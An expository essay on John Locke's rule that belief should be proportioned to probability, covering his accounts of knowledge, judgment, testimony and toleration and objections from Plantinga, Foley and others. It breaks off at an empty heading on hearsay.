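# Locke's Principle of Proportionality: Matching Belief to Probability

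## Knowledge, judgment and probability in Locke's Essay

Under the principle of proportionality, a person should believe a proposition as firmly as the evidence makes it probable. John Locke (1632–1704), the English physician and philosopher, set out this rule in the fourth and last book of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which was published in 1689 but dated 1690 on its title page. The rule's name is modern. Locke did not name it, but described how a mind behaves if it "will proceed rationally". Scholars cite the Essay by book, chapter and section, so IV.xv.5, where Locke states the rule most fully, is Book IV, chapter 15, section 5.

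Locke needed a rule for matching belief to probability because he thought that people know very little but still have to act. Most of this section explains that view, since Locke used "knowledge", "judgment" and "probability" in senses a modern reader will not expect.

### The occasion of Book IV

Locke says in the *Epistle to the Reader*, which opens the Essay, that the book began when five or six friends met in his rooms to discuss a subject "very remote from this" and ran into difficulties on every side. He proposed that they first find out which questions the human understanding is fit to handle. He admits that he wrote the book in "incoherent parcels" with long gaps between them.

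In the Introduction, Locke gives a wider motive. Anyone who surveys people's opinions will find that they contradict one another yet are held with great assurance, and may begin to suspect that there is no truth, or that people have no means of reaching it. He proposes to look for the boundary between opinion and knowledge, and then for the measures by which, where certainty is missing, "we ought to regulate our assent and moderate our persuasion".

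The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff (1996), in *John Locke and the Ethics of Belief*, traces this concern to the religious history of Europe. Most of the continent had once shared a moral and religious tradition, but that tradition had split into warring factions, and people who could no longer settle disputes by appeal to common authorities needed another way to form their beliefs. According to John Stackhouse's review of the book in Christianity Today, *Wolterstorff's Philosophical Archaeology* (2004), medieval scholars had trusted that a reader who ranked the texts properly, with the Bible first, and interpreted them with enough skill would find St Paul, Virgil, Aristotle and Augustine in agreement.

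Locke names no church or war in the Introduction, so Wolterstorff's claim depends on reading the book in its historical context. Locke's life gives the claim some support. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *John Locke* (1967), notes that Locke spent some years in Holland as a political refugee and lost his place at Christ Church, his Oxford college, because the king suspected his politics. Ryle adds that Catholics and Calvinists of the period agreed at least that one ought not to tolerate error. They needed to learn how much confidence their evidence entitled them to.

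Ryle concludes that the Essay is "much less a theory of knowledge than it is a theory of opinion". He anticipates the objection that this lesson is too obvious to be a great contribution, and replies that it is obvious only because Locke made it so. Mark Boespflug (2023), in *Locke's Twilight of Probability*, similarly sees a "powerful case" for ranking Locke's theory of rational assent above his theory of knowledge. Nicholas Jolley finds the fundamental motive of Locke's thought in toleration, while a reviewer of his *Toleration and Understanding in Locke*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that morality is its unifying theme. Both are describing Locke's work as a whole, so one can accept either view and still agree with Ryle about the Essay. Although assent gets only seven chapters near the end of a very long book, Locke's stated purpose seems to support Ryle, since the Introduction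 lists the grounds and degrees of belief among the things he set out to examine.

Those seven chapters, IV.xiv to IV.xx, cover, in order, judgment, probability, the degrees of assent, reason, the boundary between faith and reason, enthusiasm (by which Locke means a groundless conviction of private revelation from God) and the causes of wrong assent. Boespflug and Robert Pasnau point out in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that Locke was reluctant to make large additions to the Essay and added the chapter on enthusiasm only in the fourth edition, of 1700.

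### What Locke counts as knowledge

For Locke, an idea is whatever the mind has before it when a person thinks, such as the colour white or the notion of a triangle. He defines knowledge as the perception that ideas agree or disagree (*An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, IV.i.2). To know that white is not black, for example, is to perceive that the two ideas disagree. Someone who does not perceive this may "fancy, guess, or believe" that white is not black, but does not have knowledge of it.

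For Locke, ideas can agree or disagree in four ways. "Blue is not yellow" concerns identity, and "two triangles on equal bases between the same parallels are equal" concerns relation. "A magnet acts on iron" concerns coexistence, meaning that qualities go together in one substance. "God exists" concerns real existence.

Sometimes the mind immediately sees that two ideas agree, as it sees that three is more than two. Locke calls this intuitive knowledge and compares it to bright sunshine, which a person cannot help seeing once he turns his eyes that way. When the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it can sometimes connect them through other ideas, which Locke calls "proofs". If it sees every connection, it has a demonstration.

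Knowledge through the senses fits the definition less well. Locke says that a person looking at a sheet of paper knows that something outside him exists and causes his idea of white. He grants that this is not quite as certain as intuition or demonstration but insists that it is still knowledge. Alvin Plantinga, in *Living by Reason*, part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, finds that Locke vacillates about what exactly the person knows. In some passages we know everyday facts about the trees in the yard, but in the more careful ones we know only that something or other is causing our ideas of them.

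On either reading, the knowledge lasts no longer than the sensation. Locke gives the example of a man he saw a minute ago but no longer sees. The man could have ceased to exist in a thousand ways, and the fact that he existed then does not mean he must exist now, so Locke does not know that he does. Nor does Locke know that the millions of people he has never seen exist. He has no doubt that they do, and he thinks it reasonable to act on the assumption, "but this is but probability, not knowledge". Much of natural science is also only probable. Observers always find that gold, with its colour and weight, also survives fire, but they do not perceive why these qualities must go together, so their general claims about gold fall short of certainty.

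One of Locke's examples shows why a rule is needed here. He remembers seeing water with finely coloured bubbles on it, so he knows that both existed. Once they are out of his sight, he no longer knows that either exists, but it is far more probable that the water does, since water usually lasts longer than bubbles. If he could only know or not know, he would have to treat the two propositions alike, which would be foolish.

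### Judgment

Locke has little patience with people who insist on certainty. In the short chapter *Of Judgment* (IV.xiv), he writes that a man who will not eat until he has a demonstration that the food will nourish him can only "sit still and perish". Locke thinks God has put a few things in broad daylight and left people to conduct most of their business in "twilight", partly to check their presumption. He thinks God has given them a second faculty, judgment, to use in that twilight.

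When a person judges, his mind joins or separates two ideas by presuming, without perceiving, that they agree or disagree. Locke calls this judgment when the mind deals directly with things, and assent or dissent when it deals with truths put into words. He prefers the term "assent" because people mostly use the faculty on truths in words.

Locke holds that people sometimes judge even where they could have knowledge. Out of laziness, lack of skill or haste, a person may fail to examine the ideas closely and settle for whatever seems likeliest, even though a demonstration is available. One person may therefore have only an opinion where another, with more patience, has knowledge.

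Locke calls a judgment right if it joins or separates ideas "as in reality things are". A right judgment is therefore a true one, and a person can reach it by luck, without weighing the evidence. The principle of proportionality concerns how carefully a person weighs the evidence, so someone can comply with it perfectly and still be wrong.

Locke holds that all error belongs to judgment. He writes in *Of Wrong Assent, or Error* that knowledge is of "visible and certain truth", so a person who is mistaken never had knowledge. A rule for assent would also be no use to someone who does know, because he cannot help assenting to what he plainly sees. Plantinga compares him to a man who has fallen off a cliff and cannot control the direction of his fall.

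### Probability and the triangle

Probability plays the role in judgment that perceived connection plays in knowledge. Locke defines it twice in *Of Probability*. His definition in IV.xv.3, "likeliness to be true", is little more than a synonym. In IV.xv.1 he more helpfully defines probability as the appearance that two ideas agree or disagree, based on proofs whose connection is not constant and unchangeable, or at least is not perceived to be. That connection holds, or seems to hold, "for the most part", which is enough to lead the mind to judge the proposition true rather than false, or the reverse.

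Locke's example is the theorem that the three angles of a triangle are equal to two right angles. One man works through the demonstration, which Locke does not spell out. A familiar version begins with a line through the top corner of the triangle, parallel to the base. Three angles meet at that corner along the line. The middle one belongs to the triangle, and the other two are equal to the two angles at the base. Together the three make a straight line, which is two right angles. The angles along the line are the proofs, because they connect the idea of the triangle's three angles with the idea of two right angles. The man knows the theorem because he sees that each step must hold.

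A second man has never worked through the demonstration, but he assents to the theorem because a mathematician of good reputation affirms it. The mathematician does not usually affirm things he does not know, least of all in mathematics, so his word is the kind of proof that "for the most part carries truth with it". But the mathematician's honesty has nothing to do with angles, and thinking about it would not bring the second man any closer to seeing why the theorem is true. Locke calls the basis of such a belief "something extraneous to the thing I believe".

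The two men accept the same theorem, which is necessarily true, but it is certain for one and merely probable for the other. Locke therefore cannot be sorting propositions into certain ones and probable ones. Probability depends on the proofs that a particular person has. Locke obscures this a little at IV.xv.6, where he speaks of a proposition as more or less probable "in itself". Plantinga thinks he is better understood as describing a relation, in which a proposition is probable to some degree relative to what is certain for the person considering it. If so, Locke anticipated the twentieth-century view of John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap, who treated probability as a logical relation between propositions. Philosophers now speak of evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition, whatever anyone believes.

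At IV.i.9 Locke discusses a harder case that falls between the two men. Someone once followed the demonstration, has since forgotten it, and remembers only that it convinced him. Locke says that he used to place this state somewhere between opinion and knowledge, but came to think it is knowledge because relations between unchanging ideas do not change. If the angles were once equal to two right angles, they always will be. He did not want to say that Newton stops knowing a theorem whenever the proof is out of his mind. The argument shows that a theorem once proved stays true. It is less clear that it shows the man knows the theorem, because he also has to be right that he once proved it, and people misremember. Locke concedes that memory decays, but infers only that demonstrative knowledge is less perfect than intuitive knowledge.

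Locke uses several of these terms in older senses. A proof is anything that supports a proposition, conclusively or not, so "evidence" is usually the nearest modern word. Assent is "receiving any proposition for true" on the strength of such proofs, without certain knowledge. Locke also calls assent "belief", "opinion" and sometimes "faith", though he later reserves "faith" for trust in revelation.

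Locke describes probability without numbers, whereas a modern reader will think of a coin with a one-half chance of landing heads, or of a forecaster who is 70 per cent confident of rain. Locke has two scales. One measures how probable a proposition is, from near certainty down to near impossibility. The other measures how firmly a person assents to it, from full assurance down to distrust. His rule is that people should match the second to the first.

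Locke says some merely probable propositions "border so near upon certainty" that people assent to them as firmly, and act on them as resolutely, as if they had a demonstration. His own belief that there are other people in the world is one of these. To tell whether he knows something in Locke's sense, a reader therefore has to ask whether he sees the connection between the ideas, not how sure he feels. If he doesn't see it, he has to ask how good his proofs are.

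## What the rule requires

A person who finds he does not know something, in Locke's strict sense, still has to decide how firmly to believe it. Locke gives his rule for this in three places in Book IV, and the wording differs enough that someone could follow one version while breaking another.

### Three statements of the rule

Locke states the rule most fully in IV.xv.5. He writes that a mind that means to be rational "ought to examine all the grounds of probability" for and against a proposition before assenting or dissenting. It should then accept or reject the proposition with a firmness proportionate to "the preponderancy of the greater grounds" on one side.

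"Preponderancy" is a word from weighing with scales, so the firmness of a belief should depend on how far one side outweighs the other, not on the total amount of evidence. Suppose one historian has two letters that date a battle to May and none for any other date, while another has twenty equally good letters for May and nineteen for June. The second historian has far more evidence but should be less sure of May. Because both sides must be weighed, Locke also thinks syllogisms, the formal arguments of the logic textbooks, are no help with probabilities (IV.xvii.5). Someone who reasons by syllogism follows a single line of argument until he loses sight of the question.

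In IV.xvi.1 of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke calls the grounds of probability "the measure whereby [assent's] several degrees are, or ought to be regulated". The phrase "are, or ought to be" leaves open whether he is describing how people believe or telling them how they should. He also adds a qualification missing from IV.xv.5, that the grounds work on a mind only as far as they appear to it. A document that a careful inquirer has missed, or an argument he cannot follow, does not count in his weighing. Two careful people can therefore both obey the rule while believing the same proposition with different firmness.

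The last statement, IV.xix.1, comes from the chapter that Locke added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700. He asks there how a man can tell whether he loves truth for its own sake. The one unerring mark, he says, is that such a man does not hold any proposition with "greater assurance than the proofs it is built upon will warrant". "Assurance" here means firmness in general, not the highest degree of it. Locke sets an upper limit on firmness here, but no lower one.

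Suppose two doctors tell a woman that she is allergic to penicillin, and a blood test gives the same result. She has no evidence against it, yet she only mildly suspects that she is allergic. She violates the rule in IV.xv.5, because her assent is much weaker than her evidence supports. She doesn't violate the rule in IV.xix.1, which forbids only assent stronger than the evidence warrants, so even a man who believed nothing beyond what he strictly knew would satisfy it.

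Modern notation, which Locke does not use, makes the difference exact. Let f(A) be the firmness with which a person believes A, and p(A) the probability of A on her evidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Locke asks for f(A) = p(A) in IV.xv.5, but only for f(A) ≤ p(A) in IV.xix.1.

The two statements are equivalent if a person's firmness in A and her firmness in not-A always add up to 1, as modern credences do. The upper limit applies to not-A as well, so f(not-A) ≤ 1 − p(A). Since f(A) = 1 − f(not-A), it follows that f(A) ≥ p(A), and with the limit on A this gives f(A) = p(A). The woman who only mildly suspects an allergy would then have to be fairly confident that she has none, and she has no evidence for that. But nothing in Locke suggests that the two degrees of firmness must add up to 1, so for him the statements differ. He lists doubt and wavering among the states that evidence can produce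 (IV.xvi.9), and a person who wavers may lean very little either way.

Locke probably did not mean to weaken the rule. In the next section, IV.xix.2, he writes that truth should command assent "in proportion to that evidence which it carries with it", which rules out too little assent as well as too much. He was writing against people who claimed private revelations from God, and their fault was always too much assent. Plantinga, in *Living by Reason*, quotes IV.xix.1 as if it were another way of telling people to match belief to probability. That seems right as an account of what Locke intended. But the argument Locke gives in IV.xix.1, discussed below, supports only the upper limit.

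### Gathering, appraising and fitting

The name "principle of proportionality" is recent, but Locke himself writes "proportionably" in IV.xv.5 and asks people "to proportion the assent" to the evidence in IV.xvi.9. The label seems to come from Wolterstorff, who gives it to one of three duties that he finds in Locke. The credit is a little uncertain, because First Things' *Lockean Individualism*, a short article on the philosopher Richard Foley, says that Foley took the three duties from Plantinga. However, Plantinga does not use the label in *Living by Reason* or divide the rule into three. H. H. Price, an Oxford philosopher, calls the rule Locke's "Ethics of Belief" in his lecture *Degrees of Assent*. That phrase goes back to an 1877 essay by the Cambridge mathematician W. K. Clifford.

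The three duties Wolterstorff identifies are to gather evidence about a proposition, to judge how probable the evidence makes it, and to match one's confidence to that probability. Locke combines them in the single long sentence of IV.xv.5.

A person can gather and appraise evidence well but fail to match her belief to it, or match her belief to evidence she has gathered badly. Suppose Anna runs a shop with her brother, and money has gone missing from the till on five days. She compares the till records with the rota, questions the staff, and checks that she has not miscounted. Her brother was alone at the till on all five days, and nobody else worked on more than two of them. He has been short of money, though he has never stolen before. She concludes that he very probably took it, and she would say the same to a friend who had these facts about an employee. Yet she remains nearly sure that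 he is innocent, so her confidence does not fit her own appraisal. If she had instead spoken only to his friends, and believed him innocent exactly as firmly as their word warranted, her confidence would fit her evidence, but she would have gathered that evidence badly.

Stapleford (2012), in *Epistemic Duties and Failure to Understand One's Evidence*, would doubt that Anna is possible as described. He thinks that a person who clearly sees that her evidence supports a proposition cannot help believing it. Someone who "just can't" believe it, for emotional reasons, has not really taken the evidence in, so Anna would have failed to appraise hers. Whether he is right depends on how much control people have over their assent. His claim seems less plausible for degrees of belief than for plain belief and disbelief, since the evidence might move Anna some of the way and still leave her more trusting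 than she should be.

Philosophers also disagree about the duty to gather evidence. In First Things' summary, Foley describes the rule as a duty to base one's opinions on the evidence one has, which he takes to mean what one knows with certainty. Stapleford agrees that the duty concerns evidence already in hand. If a colleague says there is a bird in the tree behind me, turning round to see its colour gives me new evidence but, on Stapleford's account, does not make me more rational. I become more rational by remembering that the colleague is a habitual prankster and taking that into account.

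Locke seems to require more than matching belief to the evidence one already has. He expects people to have "searched into all the particulars" that they could imagine might throw light on a question (IV.xvi.1). A story of Clifford's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), gives a good reason to agree with him. A shipowner suspects that his ship is unsound, talks himself out of his doubts, sells tickets for an ocean crossing, and collects the insurance when it sinks. This shipowner had evidence and suppressed it. If the duty covered only evidence in hand, a shipowner who deliberately avoided learning about his ship's condition would have done nothing wrong.

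But a duty to gather evidence needs a limit, because nobody can examine all the grounds for everything he believes. Locke himself says that hardly anyone has the "leisure, patience, and means" to collect all the proofs bearing on most of his opinions (IV.xvi.3). One solution is to let the duty vary with the importance of the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke is strict in the search for scientific knowledge and in matters of "maximal concernment". The entry applies the demand for sufficient evidence to important matters, but the demand for the right degree of firmness to every belief. This division is sensible, since I need not investigate whether my neighbour's cat is six or seven years old, but I should not be sure of its age on a guess.

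Stapleford offers a different solution, which treats Locke's rule as an imperfect duty, Immanuel Kant's term for a duty that sets a general end without prescribing particular acts. Kant's standard example is the duty to help people in need, which binds everyone but leaves each person some choice about whom to help, when and how much. Stapleford argues that people must likewise think carefully about their evidence sometimes and to some extent. Doing so always deserves credit, but failing to do so on a given occasion need not deserve blame. He needs this latitude because any experience supports infinitely many propositions, and every belief has infinitely many logical consequences. The philosopher Mark Nelson infers from this that people have no positive duties about belief. Stapleford replies that it shows only that nobody can fulfill the duty completely.

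That seems a fair account of gathering and appraising, but it fits badly with the upper limit in IV.xix.1. Locke says there that anyone who goes beyond his proofs does not love truth for its own sake, and he leaves no room for doing so now and then. Stapleford grants that his understanding of the rule is probably quite different from Locke's. Thébert (2022), in *Locke's Ethics of Virtuous Thinking*, also shifts the emphasis from single beliefs, and reads Locke as recommending good habits of thought.

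### Relying on memory

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke does not require a person to have the evidence for a belief before his mind whenever he holds it (IV.xvi.1–2), though a strict reading of IV.xv.5 might suggest otherwise. He argues that people would have to either remember every proof for every opinion, in the right order, when the proofs on a single question may fill a large volume, or re-examine all their opinions every day. Both are impossible. If people kept only the opinions they could defend on the spot, most would become sceptics, or would change their minds whenever someone who had recently studied a question offered an argument they could not answer.

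Locke therefore requires only that people have once "with care and fairness sifted the matter as far as they could". Afterwards they may rely on "the testimony of their memories". They remember that they found the proposition probable and roughly how firmly they judged that it deserved to be believed.

Locke lets people rely on a past judgment only if they really examined the question. He admits that sticking to past judgments often causes great obstinacy in error, but he blames this on judging before examining, not on relying on memory. Many people, he says, think they judged rightly only because they never questioned their opinions, which amounts to thinking so "because they never judged at all". In his experience, those who have examined their opinions least hold them most fiercely.

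Even someone who examines the evidence honestly cannot be sure, as a person with knowledge can, that no undiscovered proof will overturn their conclusion. In matters of probability, there may always be evidence "behind, and yet unseen" that would favor the other side. Locke accepts this risk because people have to take a side on questions that matter to them and cannot put off the decision.

If memory is a kind of witness, it should be a fallible one, and Locke thinks that testimony grows weaker with each step away from its source (IV.xvi.10). A judgment that someone made carefully twenty years ago, and can no longer reconstruct, might then deserve less confidence than it did at first. Locke does not discuss this difficulty and writes as though the old degree of assent carries over. He may think that testimony weakens only when it passes from one person to another. But people do misremember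 how carefully they once looked into something, and anyone who balances all the grounds ought to count that possibility too.

### The case for toleration

Locke uses his point about memory to argue for mutual toleration (IV.xvi.4). Nearly everyone must hold some opinions without certain proof. A sensible person does not drop a view just because he cannot immediately answer an objection, and others would think him foolish and fickle if he did. So nobody can reasonably expect others to give up their opinions on demand, with "a blind resignation to an authority" that their own understanding does not recognise.

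Locke then applies this to two kinds of people. If the person you want to convince examines before he assents, Locke says you must let him go over the account again at his leisure. If he decides that your arguments are not worth the trouble, he is doing only what you often do yourself, and you would resent it if someone else told you what to study. The other kind of person takes his opinions on trust. Time and custom have made them seem self-evident to him, or he thinks that they came from God. He is even less likely to surrender them to a stranger, above all one who treats him badly and may have something to gain. Locke concludes that people should pity their "mutual ignorance" and work harder at informing themselves than at constraining others.

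Locke's advice to hold on to an opinion despite an unanswered objection conflicts with the rule less than it seems to. The rule tells a person to count the objection as a ground against his view. Locke says that people need not renounce an opinion on the spot, but he does not say that they may hold it as firmly as before. A person can lower his confidence a little, keep his view, and take the matter up again when he has time.

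Locke sees a gap in the argument as a defence of toleration. It rests on the fact that the people who want to impose their beliefs have mostly not examined them. Someone who had honestly examined everything he believed would have "a juster pretence" to require others to follow him. Locke answers that such people are very few, and that they find so little reason to be overbearing that nobody need fear them. This claim about human character may well be true, but the argument would not apply to a persecutor who was both well informed and sure of himself. Locke gives the claim some support in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (IV.xix.2), where he says that a man who believes beyond his evidence has already imposed on his own mind, so it is no surprise if he goes on to impose on other people's.

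### Locke's reasons for the rule

In IV.xix.1 Locke argues for the upper limit from the love of truth. Unless a proposition is self-evident, a person's only evidence for its truth is his proofs. If he believes it more firmly than those proofs warrant, the extra firmness doesn't come from evidence of its truth, so it can't come from love of truth. Locke adds that believing beyond one's proofs out of love of truth would absurdly mean loving the proposition as a truth because it might be false. The "surplusage of assurance" must therefore come from some other inclination, such as self-interest or the comfort that the belief brings.

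The argument gives a good account of what motivates people who believe beyond the evidence, but it does not show that everyone must care about truth above all else. The American philosopher William James thought that a person may sometimes have good reason to believe ahead of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly believe they will recover are more likely to do so. Locke could agree that the patient gains from the belief and still insist that the patient holds it for the sake of health, not truth. The two philosophers do not contradict each other here, because Locke is describing what a lover of truth does, and James thinks that people properly love other things too.

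Locke's argument also leaves out a risk that James noticed: people who refuse to believe without ample evidence run the "risk of losing the truth". Someone who cares about truth therefore has a reason to avoid believing too little as well as too much. With this addition, the love of truth can support the whole of IV.xv.5.

Locke's other reason is religious. He writes in IV.xvii.24 that a man who believes without any reason may be "in love with his own fancies". Such a man fails to seek truth as he ought and to obey his Maker, who gave him the power of judgment to keep him out of error. If he happens to hit on the truth, he is "in the right but by chance", and he must answer for any mistakes he makes. A man who sincerely uses his faculties has done his duty, and "though he should miss truth, he will not miss the reward of it."

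Locke judges people by how they arrived at their beliefs, not by whether the beliefs turned out true. Clifford later took a harsher version of the same view. He asked whether the owner of an unsound ship would be any less guilty if it reached port safely, and answered, "Not one jot." Locke says only that he does not know whether a lucky accident will excuse the way the man proceeded.

Scholars disagree about how far the rule depends on this religious reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading, which it associates with Wolterstorff, on which breaking the rule is morally wrong because God wills that people follow their evidence and what God wills is morally right. Martha Brandt Bolton reads Locke as mainly interested in what it is rational to believe. The text gives some support to each reading. In IV.xv.5 Locke says what a mind must do to be rational, without mentioning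 God, but in IV.xvii.24 he calls the regulation of assent a duty. A reader who does not share Locke's theology cannot rely on the reason he gives in IV.xvii.24, but can still accept his argument from the love of truth, which does not depend on that theology.

### Does the rule pass its own test?

Plantinga sees Locke as the source of what he calls the classical package, which in his view has dominated modern discussion of whether religious belief is rational. In *Back to the Present*, a section of *Warranted Christian Belief*, he describes the package as holding that religious believers need evidence, that they have an intellectual duty not to believe without it, and that the evidence must ultimately trace back to what is certain for them. He asks why anyone should accept this.

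He argues in part that people rationally hold many beliefs without treating them as hypotheses. For example, he believes that he had a banana for breakfast. He did not infer this as the best explanation of his apparent memories, and he would not have to give it up if someone produced a neater explanation of them. He aims this example mainly at recent critics of religion, who treat belief in God as a kind of scientific hypothesis. It is a weak objection to Locke, because Locke thinks that people know what they clearly remember having perceived.

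Plantinga's more serious objection, later in the same book, applies the package to itself. Part of the package is the rule that a person ought to believe a proposition only as firmly as it is probable on what is certain for him. This rule does not seem to be self-evident in the way that 2 + 1 = 3 is, since many people understand it and reject it. It is not a report of anyone's present state of mind, and nobody can see or hear that it is true, so it does not seem to be certain. It might still be probable on things that are certain, but Plantinga knows of no good argument that begins from such things and ends with the rule. If there is none, anyone who firmly accepts the rule is breaking it.

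Locke could reply that God gave people the power of judgment to keep them out of error, so they ought to use it, and that the rule describes its proper use. He thinks people can demonstrate with certainty that God exists, but few philosophers now accept his demonstration. Even those who do need not accept the rule, since God might want people to use their faculties without wanting them to rely only on what is certain. Plantinga thinks God has enabled people to believe in him without argument, so he can accept Locke's premise and still reject the conclusion.

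Stapleford suggests another reply to Plantinga, though without presenting it as one. The duty to believe rationally may be a conceptual truth. Calling someone a rational being already holds her to standards of good thinking, so saying that she ought to believe rationally adds nothing. If so, the duty might count as self-evident after all. But Plantinga can agree that people should believe rationally. He denies that this always means proportioning belief to evidence, a claim Stapleford openly assumes without argument.

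I think the best reply is more modest and appeals to people's ample experience that careful judgments go wrong less often than hasty ones. Locke counts experience as a ground of probability, so by his own standard it gives some support to the practice of weighing evidence. This reply uses the rule to assess itself, but that is fair because Plantinga's complaint was that the rule fails by its own standard. The rule also concerns degrees of belief, so if the evidence for it is only moderate, a person can obey it by accepting it with moderate firmness. Locke himself shows no such caution, and he would have to give up some of his confidence in the rule.

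Experience does not obviously support the demand that all evidence rest on certainty. Of Locke's demands, this one is the most open to objection, and a person could drop it and still match belief to evidence.

### Is Locke too optimistic?

Foley accepts much of Locke's rule but thinks it rests on assumptions Locke hardly examined. First Things quotes Foley's list of these assumptions from *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*. Locke is optimistic, because he expects people who use their minds well to arrive at accurate opinions. He is an individualist, because he wants each person to judge for himself how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. He is an egalitarian, because he means the rule for everyone, not just for an educated elite.

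Foley's main evidence is a passage in which Locke scorns borrowed opinions. Locke writes that other people's opinions floating in our brains make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. He compares them to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves when the receiver tries to spend it. Foley concludes that for Locke there is always something substandard about taking another person's word, even an expert's.

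That is fair if the standard is knowledge, which Locke is discussing in the passage. It is less fair to his account of belief. The man who accepts the theorem about triangles because a good mathematician affirms it does not know the theorem, but Locke does not object to his assent, because he counts testimony as one of the two sources of probability. He distrusts relying on an opinion merely because people one respects hold it.

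The charge of optimism is also somewhat overstated. Locke says that most people have never examined their opinions, that nearly everyone lacks the time to collect all the evidence, and that a sincere inquirer may still miss the truth. First Things reports that Foley acknowledges Locke was partly aware of such complications. But these concessions do not answer one of Foley's objections. The rule tells people to match their confidence to the probability as it appears to them. People who judge probability badly can gather evidence honestly and follow this rule, yet still end up with badly wrong beliefs, which is not what a lover of truth wants.

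Locke could answer much of this within the rule. A person who examines all the grounds should include his own record among them. If he has usually been wrong about medicines and his doctor has usually been right, weighing that evidence fairly will often lead him to take the doctor's word over his own reading of the leaflet. The rule therefore allows a good deal of deference. But each person must still decide whom to trust, and someone who judges medicines badly may also be bad at judging doctors.

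## What counts as a ground of probability

In IV.xv.4, Locke recognises only two grounds of probability. A proposition can be probable because of its "conformity" with a person's own knowledge, observation and experience, or because of others' testimony about what they have observed and experienced. A farmer who expects snow at home in January relies on the winters he has lived through. If he expects it in Moscow, where he has never been, he relies on travellers' reports.

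Witnesses can lie, make mistakes or repeat gossip, so Locke lists six things to consider when judging testimony. He only names them, but an example shows how they apply. Suppose a man reads in a pamphlet that a bridge twenty miles away has collapsed. He should ask how many people saw it fall (number), whether they are honest (integrity), and whether they could tell a collapsed bridge from one closed for repair (skill). Because the report comes from a book, he should also ask what its author was trying to achieve (design). If the author owns a nearby ferry, for example, he would gain passengers if people believed the report. The details should also fit together (consistency), so the man should doubt a report that the bridge fell on Tuesday but carried mail on Wednesday. He should also find out whether anyone disagrees (contrary testimony), such as a carter who says he crossed the bridge yesterday.

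Locke does not rank the six considerations, or explain how to compare two honest witnesses who have poor eyesight with a dishonest one who sees well. He says in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that witnesses and circumstances vary too much for anyone to reduce the matter to "precise rules" (IV.xvi.9).

### The king of Siam

Locke illustrates the two grounds with a man walking on ice (IV.xv.5). If I see the man myself, I know that he is walking on ice. If someone tells me that he saw a man in England walk on frozen water in a hard winter, the story fits what people usually observe, and I will believe it unless something about the report is suspicious. If the listener was born in the tropics and has never heard of such a thing, his experience gives the story no support. The probability then depends entirely on how many people report it, how trustworthy they are, and whether they have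 any interest in lying. If the listener's experience has always been quite contrary, even a witness of spotless reputation will hardly persuade him.

Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because he thought him a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie."

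The king was wrong about ice, but he seems to have reasoned as Locke recommends. He set the word of one respectable man against everything he had ever seen water do, and his experience outweighed it. In *The King of Siam and Assent to the Existence of Ice*, the historian Rick Kennedy (2023) instead reads the story as a parable about the limits of one's own experience, meant to show that sound reasoning sometimes requires assent to a credible witness who says something very improbable. The text allows this reading, since Locke neither praises nor blames the king. But Locke tells the story to illustrate how a rational mind balances its grounds, and he introduces it by remarking that a listener like the king can hardly be persuaded. This suggests that he did not think the king had broken the rule.

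On Locke's account, an Englishman should believe the Dutch ambassador's report of ice, but the king of Siam, hearing the same words from the same honest man, should not. The king did not misjudge how probable ice was, because on this view the probability depended on what he had to go on. An awkward consequence is that the less a person has seen of the world, the more true reports he will have good reason to reject. But Locke also requires people to search out evidence, not just weigh what they have, which gave the king a reason to question other Dutchmen.

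The king also went a little too far in being "sure", which his experience did not justify. The ambassador was talking about cold weather, and the king had only ever seen water in warm weather. His experience made the report surprising, but it did not cover the case in question. Locke's rule does not settle how much anyone can infer about cold water from a lifetime of seeing warm water, and Locke treats the king's experience as "contrary" to the report without addressing this question.

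### Testimony and opinion

Locke thinks people rely most of all on the opinion of others, which he says is "no true ground of probability" (IV.xv.6). He calls it the most dangerous thing to rely on, since there is more error among men than truth. He says that if the opinions of people we know and think well of were a reason to agree with them, men would have reason to be heathens in Japan, Muslims in Turkey, Catholics in Spain and Protestants in England.

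Locke can count testimony as a ground of probability while excluding other people's opinions because a witness vouches for something he has perceived or knows. A neighbour who says he saw the river over its banks is giving testimony, but if he says that the government will fall by spring, his listener learns only that he thinks so. The mathematician who affirms the theorem about triangles counts as a witness because he has followed the proof.

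Boespflug argues that critics have mistaken Locke's low view of opinion for his view of testimony. He names Plantinga, C. A. J. Coady and Elizabeth Fricker among them. Plantinga claims that the Enlightenment distrusted testimony and tradition, and that Locke "saw them as a preeminent source of error". MacIntosh, in *Locke, Plantinga, and the Aquinas/Calvin Model*, replies with a passage from IV.xvi.8. In it, Locke considers the reports of credible historians that a general called Julius Caesar lived in Rome and defeated Pompey, which no writer contradicts. He says that a man cannot help believing them, and can doubt them as little as he doubts the existence of his own acquaintances.

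*Lockean Social Epistemology*, an article in the *Journal of Philosophy of Education*, defends Locke against a similar charge by Michael Welbourne, who wrote in 1981 that Locke could not even conceive of a community of knowledge. Locke does not count relying on a witness as knowledge, but he gives testimony a proper place in his account of belief. This defense seems right, and it also answers most of Plantinga's complaint.

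This is only a partial answer, because much of what people learn from experts is opinion in Locke's sense. A doctor who says that a drug will probably help a patient who has not yet taken it is drawing a conclusion, not reporting something she has seen or demonstrated. If her opinion is no ground at all, it is hard to see why anyone should take her advice. Locke could say that her past successes, which are a matter of experience or testimony, make it probable that she is right this time. Her opinion would then count for nothing "by itself", as he says, but for a good deal together with her record.

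Locke's argument from geography is also weaker than it looks. He thinks it absurd that a man's reasons for his religion should depend on the country he was born in, but he doesn't seem to mind that the King of Siam's reasons for denying that water freezes depend on the same thing. The difference must be that the king's experience of water has some bearing on ice, whereas the fact that everyone in Spain is Catholic may have no bearing on whether Catholicism is true. If they all learned it from their parents, they would have believed whatever their parents believed, so their agreement provides no more evidence than the belief of the first person who held it.

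### Hearsay

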